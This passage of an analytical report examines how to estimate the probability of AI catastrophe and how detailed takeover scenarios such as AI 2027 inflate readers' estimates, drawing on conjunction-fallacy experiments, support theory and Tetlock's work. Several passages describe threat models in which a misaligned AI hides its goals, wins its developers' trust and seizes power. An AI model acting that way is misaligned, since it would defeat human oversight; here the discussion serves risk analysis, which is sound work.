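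Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of reaching a good future would bring in too many other factors, such as people misusing aligned AI and risks unrelated to AI. But he agreed that his report could have put more emphasis on the need for a state in which nobody deploys such a system. Soares went further than Lifland and treated the risk as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several conditions could cause a catastrophe.

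### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

Harms was answering a book review by a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger gave a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds artificial superintelligent agents. If somebody does, he gave a 70 percent chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough. If it doesn't, he gave a 70 percent chance that better alignment methods work. If those fail too, he gave a 60 percent chance that a near miss frightens people into shutting the AI down, and if that doesn't happen, a 20 percent chance that the AI can't defeat humanity anyway. A catastrophe happens only if none of these five things does, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent. He considers even that an insanely high risk for the world to take.

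Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he wasn't committing it, because he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the previous safeguards had failed. He thought that a candidate who gets through three of Silver's stages will very likely get through the rest, whereas it is far from guaranteed that everyone dies even if alignment fails.

Harms answered that calling a probability conditional doesn't make it conditional. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, alignment has turned out to be harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, which is a reason to doubt the better methods too. If those also fail, the AI may be good at hiding its goals, which would make a near miss that everyone recognises less likely. If Bentham's Bulldog lowered the chance that better methods work to 50 percent and the chance of a shutdown to 40 percent, his total would rise to 6.5 percent.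 But his figures don't show whether he had already made such an adjustment. He might, for example, have already lowered the chance for better methods from 85 percent to 70.

Harms's objection about missing routes is stronger. A misaligned AI could seize power even if the vast majority of AIs are aligned, people could gradually hand over control to keep up with competitors, and someone could use an obedient AI to commit an atrocity. In the same review, Bentham's Bulldog gives that last danger a probability of 8 percent. If it doesn't overlap with the 2.6 percent that his five stages produce, his total estimate for an AI catastrophe is about 10.6 percent, or four times as high. He never claimed that the 2.6 percent covered misuse, but a reader who remembers only that number will think he is much less worried about AI than he is.

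They also disagree about how to treat the 10 percent chance that superintelligence is never built. That figure includes a worldwide ban, which MIRI is trying to bring about. A person deciding whether to support a ban needs to know how dangerous superintelligence would be if built. Bentham's Bulldog's estimates put that risk at 2.9 percent, counting only misalignment, which is slightly higher than the overall risk. The difference would be much larger for someone who thought a ban very likely and superintelligence very dangerous.

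### Counting too many routes

People who believe in the danger can make the opposite mistake by listing routes until the total looks frightening. Small overestimates add up across routes, just as small underestimates compound when probabilities are multiplied. If forty routes each deserve 0.2 percent, they total 8 percent. If an author gives each one 1 percent because anything lower feels overconfident, the total is 40 percent. Experiments described later in this report show how splitting an event into parts can affect people's judgments of it.

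Routes can also overlap. Suppose an author lists ten, each with an 8 percent chance, and adds these to get 80 percent. If the routes are independent, several can happen in the same future, and the chance of at least one is only 57 percent. If all ten happen in exactly the same futures because they have the same cause, the chance is 8 percent. Someone who only says that the argument for AI risk is disjunctive hasn't shown where in this range the probability lies.

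Harms gives an example of careless conditioning that makes the estimated risk too high. He imagines someone who estimates, for each of the next hundred years, the chance that humanity will survive superintelligence that year, assuming it has survived so far. Knowing little about a year like 2093, this person settles on 99 percent. A hundred such years give a 63 percent chance of extinction. But if humanity has lived with superintelligence for decades by 2093, it has probably found a way to keep superintelligence safe, so the chance of surviving that year should be much higher than 99 percent.

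One check against both mistakes is to list the good futures too. A forecaster who gives AI catastrophe a 40 percent chance must assign 60 percent to all other outcomes, and one who gives it 2.6 percent must assign them 97.4 percent. Good outcomes also have routes and required stages. In Bentham's Bulldog's estimate, any one of five safeguards is enough for a good outcome, whereas in Lifland's framing every developer has to avoid releasing a dangerous system.

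### Can an ending be predictable when the path is not?

A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can safely predict who will win. Some people who expect an AI takeover reason the same way. Abram Demski made a similar point in the thread about Buterin's essay, saying that a misaligned superintelligence's method of killing humans would be "probably better than any specific plan we can come up with". If so, showing that a bioweapon plot would fail is only weak evidence of safety, because the AI could see the defences and choose another method.

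The prediction about chess rests on both players' past results rather than the moves of this particular game. The Elo rating system gives a player rated *d* points above her opponent an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), counting a draw as half a point, so a player 800 points ahead should score about 99 percent. We can trust the formula because people have compared ratings with results over an enormous number of games, but there is no such record for humanity against a superintelligence.

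Chess also guarantees several things that are disputed for AI. The players want opposite results, while an AI might not want anything that requires taking power from humans. They also start with equal material, while an AI might start without factories, weapons or legal authority. A grandmaster who starts without her queen can lose to players she would normally beat. Finally, skill decides most chess games, but it might not decide a conflict between an AI and humans. In noughts and crosses, for example, even a perfect player can't beat someone who knows how to force a draw.

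Kokotajlo's version of the argument starts with a secretly misaligned AI, the first superintelligence, that both the company that built it and the US government trust. He writes that the AI is then the better player and also has "the better hand of cards". That makes its victory much easier to predict, but most of the uncertainty then lies in whether an AI would become misaligned, hide it, and win that trust in the first place.

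To claim that the ending is predictable, then, people need evidence about AI goals, about how large an advantage intelligence gives in a real conflict, and about what each side would start with. Researchers can gather some of it before any takeover, for example by testing whether hidden goals survive safety training and whether defenders using a slightly weaker AI can hold off attackers using the best one. Yudkowsky offers some historical evidence in the same thread, noting that nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. This is a reason to doubt that defences will arrive in time, though one case can't show how often they fail to. Writing more stories that end in takeover would add much less evidence, because writers choose how their stories end.

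## Why does added detail make a story feel more likely?

Adding a detail to a story often makes it feel more probable, even though it can never make the story more probable. The claim that China falls behind in AI and then steals an American model can sound more believable than the claim that China steals an American model, because it includes a reason for the theft. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging a detailed claim more probable than a less detailed claim that it implies.

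### Linda the bank teller

The best-known demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They invented a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a student, she studied philosophy, worried a great deal about discrimination, and joined anti-nuclear protests. People ranked eight statements about her by probability. One was that Linda is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

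Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so a person can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. But 89 percent of undergraduates with no training in statistics ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable. So did 85 percent of a group of doctoral students in decision science, who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics.

The other six statements might have distracted people from the comparison, so Tversky and Kahneman showed 142 undergraduates only the two about bank tellers. Even then, 85 percent chose the feminist bank teller as more likely. With another group, they changed the shorter statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57 percent still rated the longer one as more likely. When they asked people which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56 percent chose the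 longer one. Training did help once the comparison was this obvious. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent got it wrong.

Tversky and Kahneman think people judge probability by representativeness, which is how well a claim matches their picture of the person or situation. Linda doesn't resemble a typical bank teller, but she seems a bit more like a feminist one. A separate group of students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical person of each kind, and their average ranking nearly matched the ranking by probability (a correlation of 0.98). When the researchers left out the description and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the two statements correctly, so the extra detail misled people only when it fitted something they already had in mind.

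A detail that clashes with the rest of a story doesn't make it feel more likely. In another problem, which described Bill as dull and unimaginative, people ranked "is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" as less likely than either of its parts.

People who know the subject make the same mistake. The researchers asked 103 doctors about cases such as a woman with a blood clot in her lungs, which typically causes shortness of breath but very rarely causes partial paralysis. In direct comparisons, the doctors ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone an average of 91 percent of the time.

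### The invasion of Poland

Most details in a takeoff story are causes and effects rather than facts about someone's personality, and Tversky and Kahneman tested these too. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations that year. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together.

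The effect was smaller in a question about American oil consumption. Forecasters put the chance of a 30 percent fall in consumption at 0.22 percent, and the chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36 percent. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people who hear about such a large fall in consumption will think of a price rise anyway.

To check whether the causal link was responsible, the researchers asked students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Fifty-eight percent wrongly chose the second answer. When the longer statement instead said that one man had had a heart attack and a second, unrelated man was over 55, the error rate fell to 29 percent.

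One explanation is that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause had already happened than to judge how likely both are to happen. The first probability is usually higher, so people overestimate the second. In terms of the chain rule, for a cause A and an effect B, readers think about P(B given A) and don't reduce it enough for the chance that A never happens.

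Many steps in *AI 2027* can seem natural given the step before. If China were far behind, its leaders might well want to steal OpenBrain's model, and if the theft succeeded, the American committee might well be afraid to pause. A reader who finds each of these steps natural has judged only how likely it is given the previous one. To estimate how likely the whole story is, she still has to multiply those probabilities together.

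Adding a plausible motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible conclusions by likelihood. 23 percent ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee above the possibility that he was a drug addict. The share was 50 percent when the description said he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. Specifying this motive rules out killings for revenge or in self-defence, so it should have lowered the ranking, if anything.

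Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. But they warn against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. A plan made of likely steps feels more likely to succeed than it is, because people neglect the many ways it could fail, each unlikely on its own.

### Imagining an event

Kahneman and Tversky suggested in 1982 that people also judge how likely an outcome is by how easily they can imagine a course of events leading to it, which they called the simulation heuristic. A published scenario makes such a course easy to imagine, because its author has already worked one out.

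Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning, then asked everyone who they thought would win. People who had imagined a Carter victory were more likely to predict one than those who had imagined a Ford victory, even though imagining the result gave neither group new evidence about how Americans would vote.

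Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found in 1982 that people who imagined being arrested, or winning a contest, then thought that event more likely to happen to them. In one of their experiments, researchers went door to door, telling some homeowners about the benefits of cable television and asking others to imagine enjoying those benefits. When the cable company later offered them a subscription, about 47 percent of those who had imagined using the service signed up, compared with about 20 percent of those who had only heard about it.

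The subscriptions show that the exercise affected real choices, but they don't show by themselves that it changed people's estimates of probability. Imagining evenings watching cable television might have made people want it more. Carroll's study is closer to the case of a reader who thinks an AI takeover is more likely after reading a story about one.

### Splitting an event into parts

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general account, called support theory, in 1994. On this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. When someone compares two descriptions A and B, the theory gives her judged probability for A as

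P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) and s(B) are the support for the two descriptions. Splitting a description into parts, which Tversky and Koehler called unpacking, usually increases its total support. It reminds people of possibilities they had missed and makes the ones they had considered more noticeable.

In one study, students estimated the probabilities of different causes for a randomly chosen death in the United States. On average, they put natural causes at 58 percent, but when they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73 percent. Splitting up unnatural causes raised the total for those from 32 percent to 53 percent. The separate estimates for all causes added up to 126 percent.

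More than 90 percent of American deaths have natural causes, so splitting up the natural causes made the students' estimates more accurate and splitting up the unnatural causes made them less accurate. A higher total after splitting up a category can correct an estimate that was too low or inflate one that was already too high.

Suppose that in someone's mind the support for "humans lose control of AI" is 2 and the support for "humans stay in control" is 8, so she puts the probability of losing control at 20 percent. She then reads an essay listing several ways to lose control, which doubles the support for that side to 4 and raises her estimate to 33 percent. If the essay had also listed the ways to stay in control, and this had doubled the support for the other side to 16, her estimate would have stayed at 20 percent. An essay that lists only the disasters can therefore change her estimate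 even if she already knew about each of them.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Someone who writes a set of scenarios might hope to avoid this problem by describing every possible outcome in detail. Scenario consultants claim that imagining different futures makes their clients less overconfident. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this claim by having political experts work through possible futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. He describes the test in his book *Expert Political Judgment*, which reports about twenty years of research on political experts' forecasts.

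The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results in his blog post *Mind Wide Open* (2006). Before the exercises, the experts' probabilities for the alternative outcomes added up to about 100 percent, as they should. Afterwards, every outcome seemed more likely to the experts, and in the Canadian exercise the average expert's probabilities added up to 158 percent.

According to Tetlock, the experts began with an abstract idea, the break-up of Canada, and filled in increasingly specific versions of it. In one version, Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay close to Ontario, and Alberta considers its options with the United States. Each story was vivid enough to seem plausible, and the experts found it hard to keep all the other possibilities in mind.

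The participants included specialists on the countries and "dilettantes", professionals judging a subject outside their own. Tetlock also divided them into foxes, who draw on many ideas and criticise their own views, and hedgehogs, who apply one big theory to everything. In a review of *Expert Political Judgment*, Steve LeCompte reports that imagining a scenario raised its judged probability more for specialists than for dilettantes, and more for foxes than for hedgehogs. Foxes are the better forecasters elsewhere in the book, but here their willingness to take unfamiliar possibilities seriously made them easier to mislead. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss such possibilities, which protected them.

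The effect was also stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same, and it grew as the scenarios became more detailed. This unevenness matters when experts correct a total that is too high. Suppose an expert starts with a 70 percent chance that Canada stays together and a 30 percent chance that it breaks up. After the exercise, she gives 68 percent to staying together and a total of 90 percent to the different kinds of break-up. If she divides everything by 1.58 to make the total 100 percent, she gets 43 percent for staying together and 57 percent for a break-up. She now expects Canada to break up, even though she has learned nothing new about it.

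When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to return to the probabilities they gave before the exercise, while foxes tended to adjust towards the relative probabilities they reached during it. The expert in this example does roughly what the foxes did.

Caplan says the exercises made people less accurate, because people raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. LeCompte is more cautious and calls the evidence for this limited. Canada did stay together, but in 1995 Quebec voted against sovereignty by only about one percentage point, so an expert who gave secession a high probability may not have been far wrong. Still, the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 100 percent, so a total of 158 percent is a mistake whatever happens.

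Scenarios may not always have the effect seen in Tetlock's exercises. In later forecasting tournaments, he and his colleagues trained people to consider more possibilities while keeping their probabilities consistent.

### Did people misunderstand the questions?

Some psychologists think that many apparent errors in these experiments come from the wording. For example, people who see both statements about Linda may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. On that reading, the two statements exclude each other, and either could be more probable. Dulany and Hilton (1991), in *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, argued that an answer counts as a fallacy only if the person understood the shorter statement to mean that Linda is a bank teller, whether or not she is a feminist.

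Tversky and Kahneman checked for this in some of their problems. They asked 62 of the doctors whether they had taken a symptom to be the patient's only one or one of several, and 60 said one of several. Each Istanbul forecaster saw only one of the two claims about the superpowers. As Yudkowsky points out in his post *Conjunction Fallacy*, those who judged the suspension alone never saw the longer claim, with the invasion added, which could have led them to read theirs as "suspension but no invasion".

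In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) raised a deeper objection, about the word "probability". In ordinary speech, a probable story can mean a credible one, or one that fits the evidence. People also expect a speaker to tell them relevant things. If "probability" has its mathematical meaning, the description of Linda is irrelevant, because she can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, whatever she is like. Someone who assumes that the experimenter included the description for a reason might sensibly conclude that the question is about something other than mathematical probability.

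To test this, they gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 of them ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. They then asked the students to explain the word "probability" to an imaginary non-native speaker of German. Only 7 of the students' 39 explanations were mathematical. Of the 15 who had broken the rule, 12 gave no mathematical explanation at all. The sample is small, and because the explanations came after the answers, some students may have been justifying what they had already done. But the result is good evidence that many of them weren't trying to calculate anything.

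Other experiments are harder to explain in this way. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to bet on which sequence of colours would appear in twenty rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can't win unless the shorter one wins too. But its proportion of green is closer to the die's, and 65 percent of the students playing for real money chose it. The question never used the word "probability". The Istanbul forecasters were professionals, and they had to answer in percentages.

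Both sides agree that people do better when they count cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55. Of these students, 65 percent wrongly gave a higher number for the second group. Only 25 percent made this error when asked how many men out of 100 fell into each group, and 11 percent did when first asked how many of the 100 were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman think counting helps people see that the second group lies inside the first. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think it helps mainly because "how many" is less ambiguous than "how probable".

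In 2001 Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman tried to settle part of this dispute through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on experiments in advance, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. The two men disagreed about whether asking for frequencies eliminates the error, and whether earlier errors came from some people taking "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group. The error persisted in some versions they tried, but it depended on the wording, and they still interpreted the results differently.

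A reader who calls the scenario *AI 2027* "very plausible" may only mean that each event follows sensibly from the one before. She makes a mistake about probability only if she then bets, plans or forecasts as though the whole sequence of events were likely.

### Noise and new information

The cognitive scientist Fintan Costello and the mathematical physicist Paul Watts offered another explanation in 2014, called the probability-plus-noise model. They suppose that people estimate a probability by recalling examples and counting how many fit, but sometimes misread an example. If the true proportion is P and the chance of misreading each example is d, the average estimate will be

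(1 − 2d) × P + d

Misreading examples pushes estimates of low probabilities up and estimates of high ones down. If a single claim and a longer claim are almost equally probable, random errors will sometimes give the longer one the higher estimate. If the chance of misreading is the same for both, this should happen at most about half the time, too rarely to explain why 85 percent of people rate the longer claim as more probable in the Linda problem. Costello and Watts allow for more misreading when a claim has two parts. Suppose the shorter claim has a true probability of 5 percent and the longer one 4.5 percent. If people misread 10 percent of examples for the shorter claim and 15 percent for the longer, their average estimates will be 14 percent and about 18 percent.

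If readers judged scenarios in this way, a very detailed one would seem much more likely than it is. Suppose they misread 5 percent of examples, whatever the claim. On average, they would estimate about 14 percent for a broad claim with a true probability of 10 percent, and about 5 percent for a story with a true probability of 0.03 percent, like the twelve-step story with three dates described earlier. The broad claim is more than 300 times as likely as the story, but it would seem less than three times as likely.

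A forecaster can also have a good reason to raise her estimate when she hears a detail. Suppose a forecaster in Istanbul thinks of a few ways in which the superpowers might suspend relations and puts their total probability at 0.14 percent. A colleague then mentions Poland, which she had forgotten, and she gives a 0.4 percent chance to an invasion there followed by a suspension. That is higher than her first estimate for any suspension, so she has learned that the first estimate was too low and should raise it to 0.54 percent, the sum of the two.

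Because different people answered the two questions in Istanbul, the results can't show how many of them were in this position. Tversky and Kahneman use "fallacy" for mistakes in a direct comparison and speak only of "conjunction errors" when separate groups give inconsistent estimates. The forecasters almost certainly knew about the danger to Poland, whose government had declared martial law seven months earlier, but they may not have thought of it when they answered a question about diplomatic relations.

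The same applies to a reader who has never considered that spies could steal a trained model. *AI 2027* may give her a good reason to think such a theft more likely. If it does, she should raise her probability for theft of any kind, by any country and in any year, at least as much as her probability for the version in the story. If only the version in the story seems more likely to her, *AI 2027* has not given her a good reason to think so.

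### What this means for long AI stories

Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details*, on the site Read the Sequences, draws advice from the experiments. He argues that learning to spot trick questions isn't enough, since the Istanbul forecasters saw only one claim each and had nothing to compare it with. The word "and" should have alarmed them, and they should have lowered their estimates by "a factor of four, at least". It might also have helped to think of other reasons why the superpowers could suspend relations.

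He also recommends adding up how surprising the parts of a claim are, rather than letting a plausible part make up for an implausible one. He measures surprise in bits, where each bit halves the probability. If President Reagan supporting unwed mothers has 4 bits of surprise and him cutting funding for local governments has 1 bit, both together have 5 bits, or about a 3 percent chance. The 1 bit has to be the surprise of the cut given that Reagan supports unwed mothers, because adding bits is the chain rule of probability with logarithms.

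The factor of four is a poor general rule. It comes from one question, in which the estimate for the longer claim was about 3.4 times that for the shorter one. Dividing the longer claim's estimate by 3.4 would only make the two equal, and the right correction depends on how often a suspension would follow an invasion rather than some other event. Applying the rule to every detail would give a twenty-detail story less than one chance in a trillion, even if each detail almost followed from the one before.

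Yudkowsky's more useful suggestion is to take each detail separately and ask how the author knows it. For example, when someone describes a future war fought with nanotechnology that begins when China rejects an international agreement, he asks why it should be China. Evidence for one part of a story is not evidence for the rest. The AI Futures Project's research on computing power supports its account of how much OpenBrain could have in 2026, but not its claim that Chinese spies steal Agent-2 the following February. A reader impressed by the research may well trust both.

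It is uncertain how strongly the experiments apply to a story as long as *AI 2027*. The Istanbul question is similar in some ways, since its participants were professionals and its details were linked political events. But it added only one event, and Tversky and Kahneman chose their details to produce errors. They say their problems can't show how common such errors are in general. Readers of a long story also have more chances to notice something that clashes with what they believe. Marcus and Harms both read *AI 2027* closely and found more to object to because of its details. But Tetlock's experts were misled more as their scenarios became more detailed, so the effect doesn't seem to stop after the first detail or two.

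Its authors already say that *AI 2027* has a tiny probability of happening as written. It matters more whether reading the story changes how likely people think it is that we will lose control of AI by any route. The conjunction experiments don't measure this. Carroll's election study and Tetlock's exercises come closer, and they suggest that a reader's estimate could rise even if the story taught her nothing.

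She can check for this by writing down her probabilities for several outcomes, good and bad, before and after reading. If her probabilities for the bad ones have gone up, she should be able to say which she had underestimated and why, and which other outcomes she now thinks are less likely. It may also help to imagine 1,000 futures and estimate in how many an American company builds a superhuman AI researcher by a given year, in how many of those the AI is misaligned, and in how many of those its developers keep using it. The health-survey results suggest that counting this way would make it harder to give the full story a higher number than one of its parts, though her numbers could still be wrong.

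None of the experiments described here used a story about AI. A direct test could randomly assign people to read a takeover story, an equally detailed story with a good ending, or a plain list of the facts and arguments behind both. Everyone would then estimate the probability of each kind of ending. If each story raised readers' estimates for its own ending, and the list raised neither estimate, the effect would come from the storytelling rather than the information.

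## What can writing a scenario teach that a probability cannot?

Two forecasters can both put the chance of an AI takeover at 20 percent and disagree about how it would happen. One may expect research to speed up suddenly inside a single company, while the other expects governments to hand over power gradually across thirty years. If they wrote out what happens year by year, they would soon have to consider questions they hadn't been asked, such as who notices the danger first and what that person would gain by keeping quiet.

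In *forecasts vs. fiction*, Kokotajlo describes exercises in which people had three hours to write a scenario and another hour to read everyone else's. The organisers taped the stories to a wall, ordered from the fastest takeoff to the slowest. Any two writers could then look for where their stories diverged. For example, the stories might match for three years, after which one has an explosion in AI's abilities and the other has AI gradually changing the economy. The writers would then know what to argue about, and because both had committed to dates, they could later check whose story was closer to what happened.

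### Asking what happens next

Kokotajlo also thinks writers learn things they would otherwise have missed. His first example comes from *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he published in 2021. When he reached the years in which huge numbers of people talk to chatbots, he had to consider what the chatbots would say when asked about their feelings and opinions. He guessed that companies would train them to repeat an approved answer, that this would make them dull, and that users would then demand more personality. He says none of this would have occurred to him if he hadn't been writing year by year.

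The second example comes from an unpublished scenario he wrote at OpenAI. Suppose one company pulls ahead and its AI starts to speed up its research. The companies a few months behind now have a reason to raise safety concerns publicly, because regulation would hold back the leader. They might call for rules they had opposed when they expected to win. Someone campaigning for regulation could use this, since it suggests some of her strongest allies may appear late and for selfish reasons.

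The third example came up in one of the tabletop exercises for *AI 2027*. The players had their AIs design a lie detector that works on humans, and it changed the treaty talks. Each government could ask the other's leaders every day whether they knew of anyone on their side breaking the treaty. Anyone who wanted to cheat would have to hide it from their own chain of command, so both sides had more reason to sign. But the president also used the machine to test his own people's loyalty. Many of them were only pretending to be loyal, and a coup and a countercoup followed in the game.

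In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests that officials could get around a lie detector by running a secret programme without telling the president. They could then send him to take the test, and he would honestly deny everything. Alexander also considers a lie detector for AIs. It would make alignment much easier, but humans would have to trust the AIs that built and tested it.

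Other items on Alexander's list come from combining two claims. For example, the team assumed that the best open-source models, which anyone can download, would stay a year or two behind the leading companies, and that takeoff would last only a year or two. Together, these assumptions imply that when the leading systems pass human level, the open ones will be only slightly better than the best models of 2025, and so too weak to check a superintelligence. This conclusion depends on both assumptions. If takeoff lasted ten years, open models with the same lag would be fairly close behind for most of that time.

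He also came to expect that people would fear AI's use in hacking before its use in making bioweapons. AIs are improving especially fast at programming, a hacker doesn't need a laboratory, and the world has more hackers than would-be bioterrorists. Governments would then have to deal with dangerous AI earlier, and might already have some rules in place when AI became able to help make a bioweapon. A forecaster who estimated the two dangers separately could easily miss that an early scare over hacking might reduce the danger from bioweapons.

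All this evidence comes from people who like the method. *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year of full-time work, and they would probably have discovered something in any format if they had thought about AI for that long. A fair test would compare them with a similar group that spent the same time listing consequences without writing a story, but I know of no such test. The discoveries are also only hypotheses. For example, companies that have fallen behind would gain from rules that slow the leader, but they might not call for them if they still hoped to catch up or feared that the rules would outlast the leader's advantage.

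### A treaty without inspectors

A writer who puts events in order has to check that each one is possible at the time it happens. When the AI Futures Project was planning *AI 2040*, its scenario of what governments should do, it wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which the project published in October 2025, explained that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify compliance, and much of that technology did not exist. So the team added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. This also changed what the team thought governments should do first.

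Writing a story about a treaty can show what technology inspectors would need and when work on it should start. Someone who only estimates a 15 percent chance of a treaty by 2030 may never consider either. Alexander says in *Introducing Plan A* that the missing technology would take one or two years to get ready, so for a treaty that starts in January 2030, work should begin by January 2028, even if the treaty still looks unlikely then. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of their interview with Kokotajlo, the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, a modest amount by the industry's standards.

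Working out the treaty also showed that a pause would have a time limit. In the plan, the two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can audit. The authors estimate that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. A cheating government could use the other 1.5 percent to build a military AI in secret. They calculate that this secret project would take more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, so a pause would still be useful. The time limit is one reason the plan has AIs about as capable as top human experts work on alignment during the 2030s, instead of stopping AI research altogether.

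*AI 2040* tests this policy by assuming that the American government makes only good decisions, while everyone else follows their own interests and tries to thwart America when that benefits them. China signs the treaty partly because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie. The story can therefore show whether the treaty would survive selfish rivals if Washington wanted it, but not whether Washington would want it. One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, objected that the plan seems to assume political leaders will share the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. He also thought it overlooked the obvious possibility that the government would take over the AI companies.

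The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. The scenario's happy ending shows what they think such a plan could achieve, but Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if the plan is carried out.

### The ending that the authors couldn't write

Before *AI 2040*, Lifland and his co-authors tried and failed to write a good ending for *AI 2027* that would still work if alignment needed more than a few months' delay. Lifland told AXRP that the failure was worth knowing about. In the ending they published, a short delay is enough, but the characters never have time to become very confident that their AI is aligned.

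How much a failure like this should change anyone's mind depends on how good the writers are at finding such stories. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a realistic good ending exists, and the writers have a 30 percent chance of finding it if it does. If they don't find one, she should lower her estimate only to about 41 percent. If their chance of finding it were 80 percent, she should lower her estimate to about 17 percent.

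There are reasons to put these writers nearer the lower figure. They got stuck on relations between governments, where they had no model like the ones they had built for computing power and takeoff speed. Real political events would also often seem implausible in a story. Someone writing in 1985 would have struggled to write a believable story in which the Soviet Union dissolved itself within seven years with little fighting, and that difficulty would have reflected her own limits more than the likelihood of the event.

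The same group later wrote a good ending with a much longer delay, in *AI 2040*. That ending was possible because people start earlier, a treaty and verification technology are in place before the last months of the race, and America has unusually wise leaders. In *AI 2027*, the choice comes in October 2027, when China is two months behind and nobody has prepared for a deal. The earlier failure to write such an ending is therefore some evidence that a slowdown is hard to sustain if it begins that late, but much weaker evidence that no good ending is available to people who start sooner.

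Kokotajlo would like optimists to write scenarios too, with at least a tenth of the detail of *AI 2027*, explaining who makes the AIs aligned, who decides what the AIs value, and who controls them. He was disappointed by a blog post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, goes from dated predictions to a wonderful future without explaining how anyone makes the AI safe. He also found it hard to believe an entry to the group's scenario contest in which the Pope gives a speech and the world moves on to global governance. But the shortage of detailed happy stories is poor evidence that nobody could write one, because by his account most of the people who know enough about AI to write about its future are too busy building it.

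### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project tests policies for this kind of failure with a method it calls scenario scrutiny. The person proposing a policy tries to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. At each point in the story, she asks what happens next and whether "the world is in equilibrium", meaning that everyone is already doing what best serves their interests, given what the others are doing. If a rival could gain by breaking a treaty and doesn't, she has to explain why.

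Trying to write a scenario should expose proposals that have no content. Many people like the sound of democratic, multinational development of artificial general intelligence, but some may have little in mind beyond the idea that democracy is good. They would find this out when they tried to describe the first year. Other proposals rely on a bad analogy. Past automation created new jobs, so a politician might promise to retrain workers who lose theirs to AI. If AI can do all office work, those workers could retrain for manual jobs, but the scenario's writer would have to say how many such jobs there are and how long it would take AI researchers to automate them too.

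Some proposals stop at a goal without saying what comes after it. The group quotes Gwern, who imagines that America beats China to artificial general intelligence, shows off its AI, and provokes China into building its own within a year. "Then what?" he asks. America could try to sabotage the Chinese project, sell China a licence, or just enjoy a year of fast growth. People who want to win the race often haven't decided what America should do in that year, although the value of winning depends almost entirely on it.

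The group's most detailed example is liability law, which would make AI companies pay for the harm their systems cause. The group applies the law to the point in *AI 2027* where OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain may lose control of the AI if it continues, but it gives up the lead to its Chinese rival if it stops. A strict liability law passed in 2026 might have prevented some risky product launches, but the group can't see how it would help with this choice.

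This is a fair challenge to anyone who offers liability as the answer to a race with misaligned AI, but it introduces the law when it would matter least. A law from 2026 would have had more than a year to affect the plot. If OpenBrain had to pay for damage done with a stolen model, it might have guarded Agent-2 better, and China might then be more than two months behind. To test the law properly, a writer has to restart the story from the day it takes effect. She may still conclude that it changes little, because a company that expects to control the world's most powerful technology may not worry much about lawsuits.

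The group accepts that liability might work better in other futures. If the main danger is people misusing AI, the courts will still exist afterwards to make the company pay. The group also accepts that a policy can be worth having even if it solves only one part of the problem. For a modest policy like this, it suggests finding a scenario in which the policy matters, then asking how likely that scenario is and how far the author had to depart from her usual expectations to write it.

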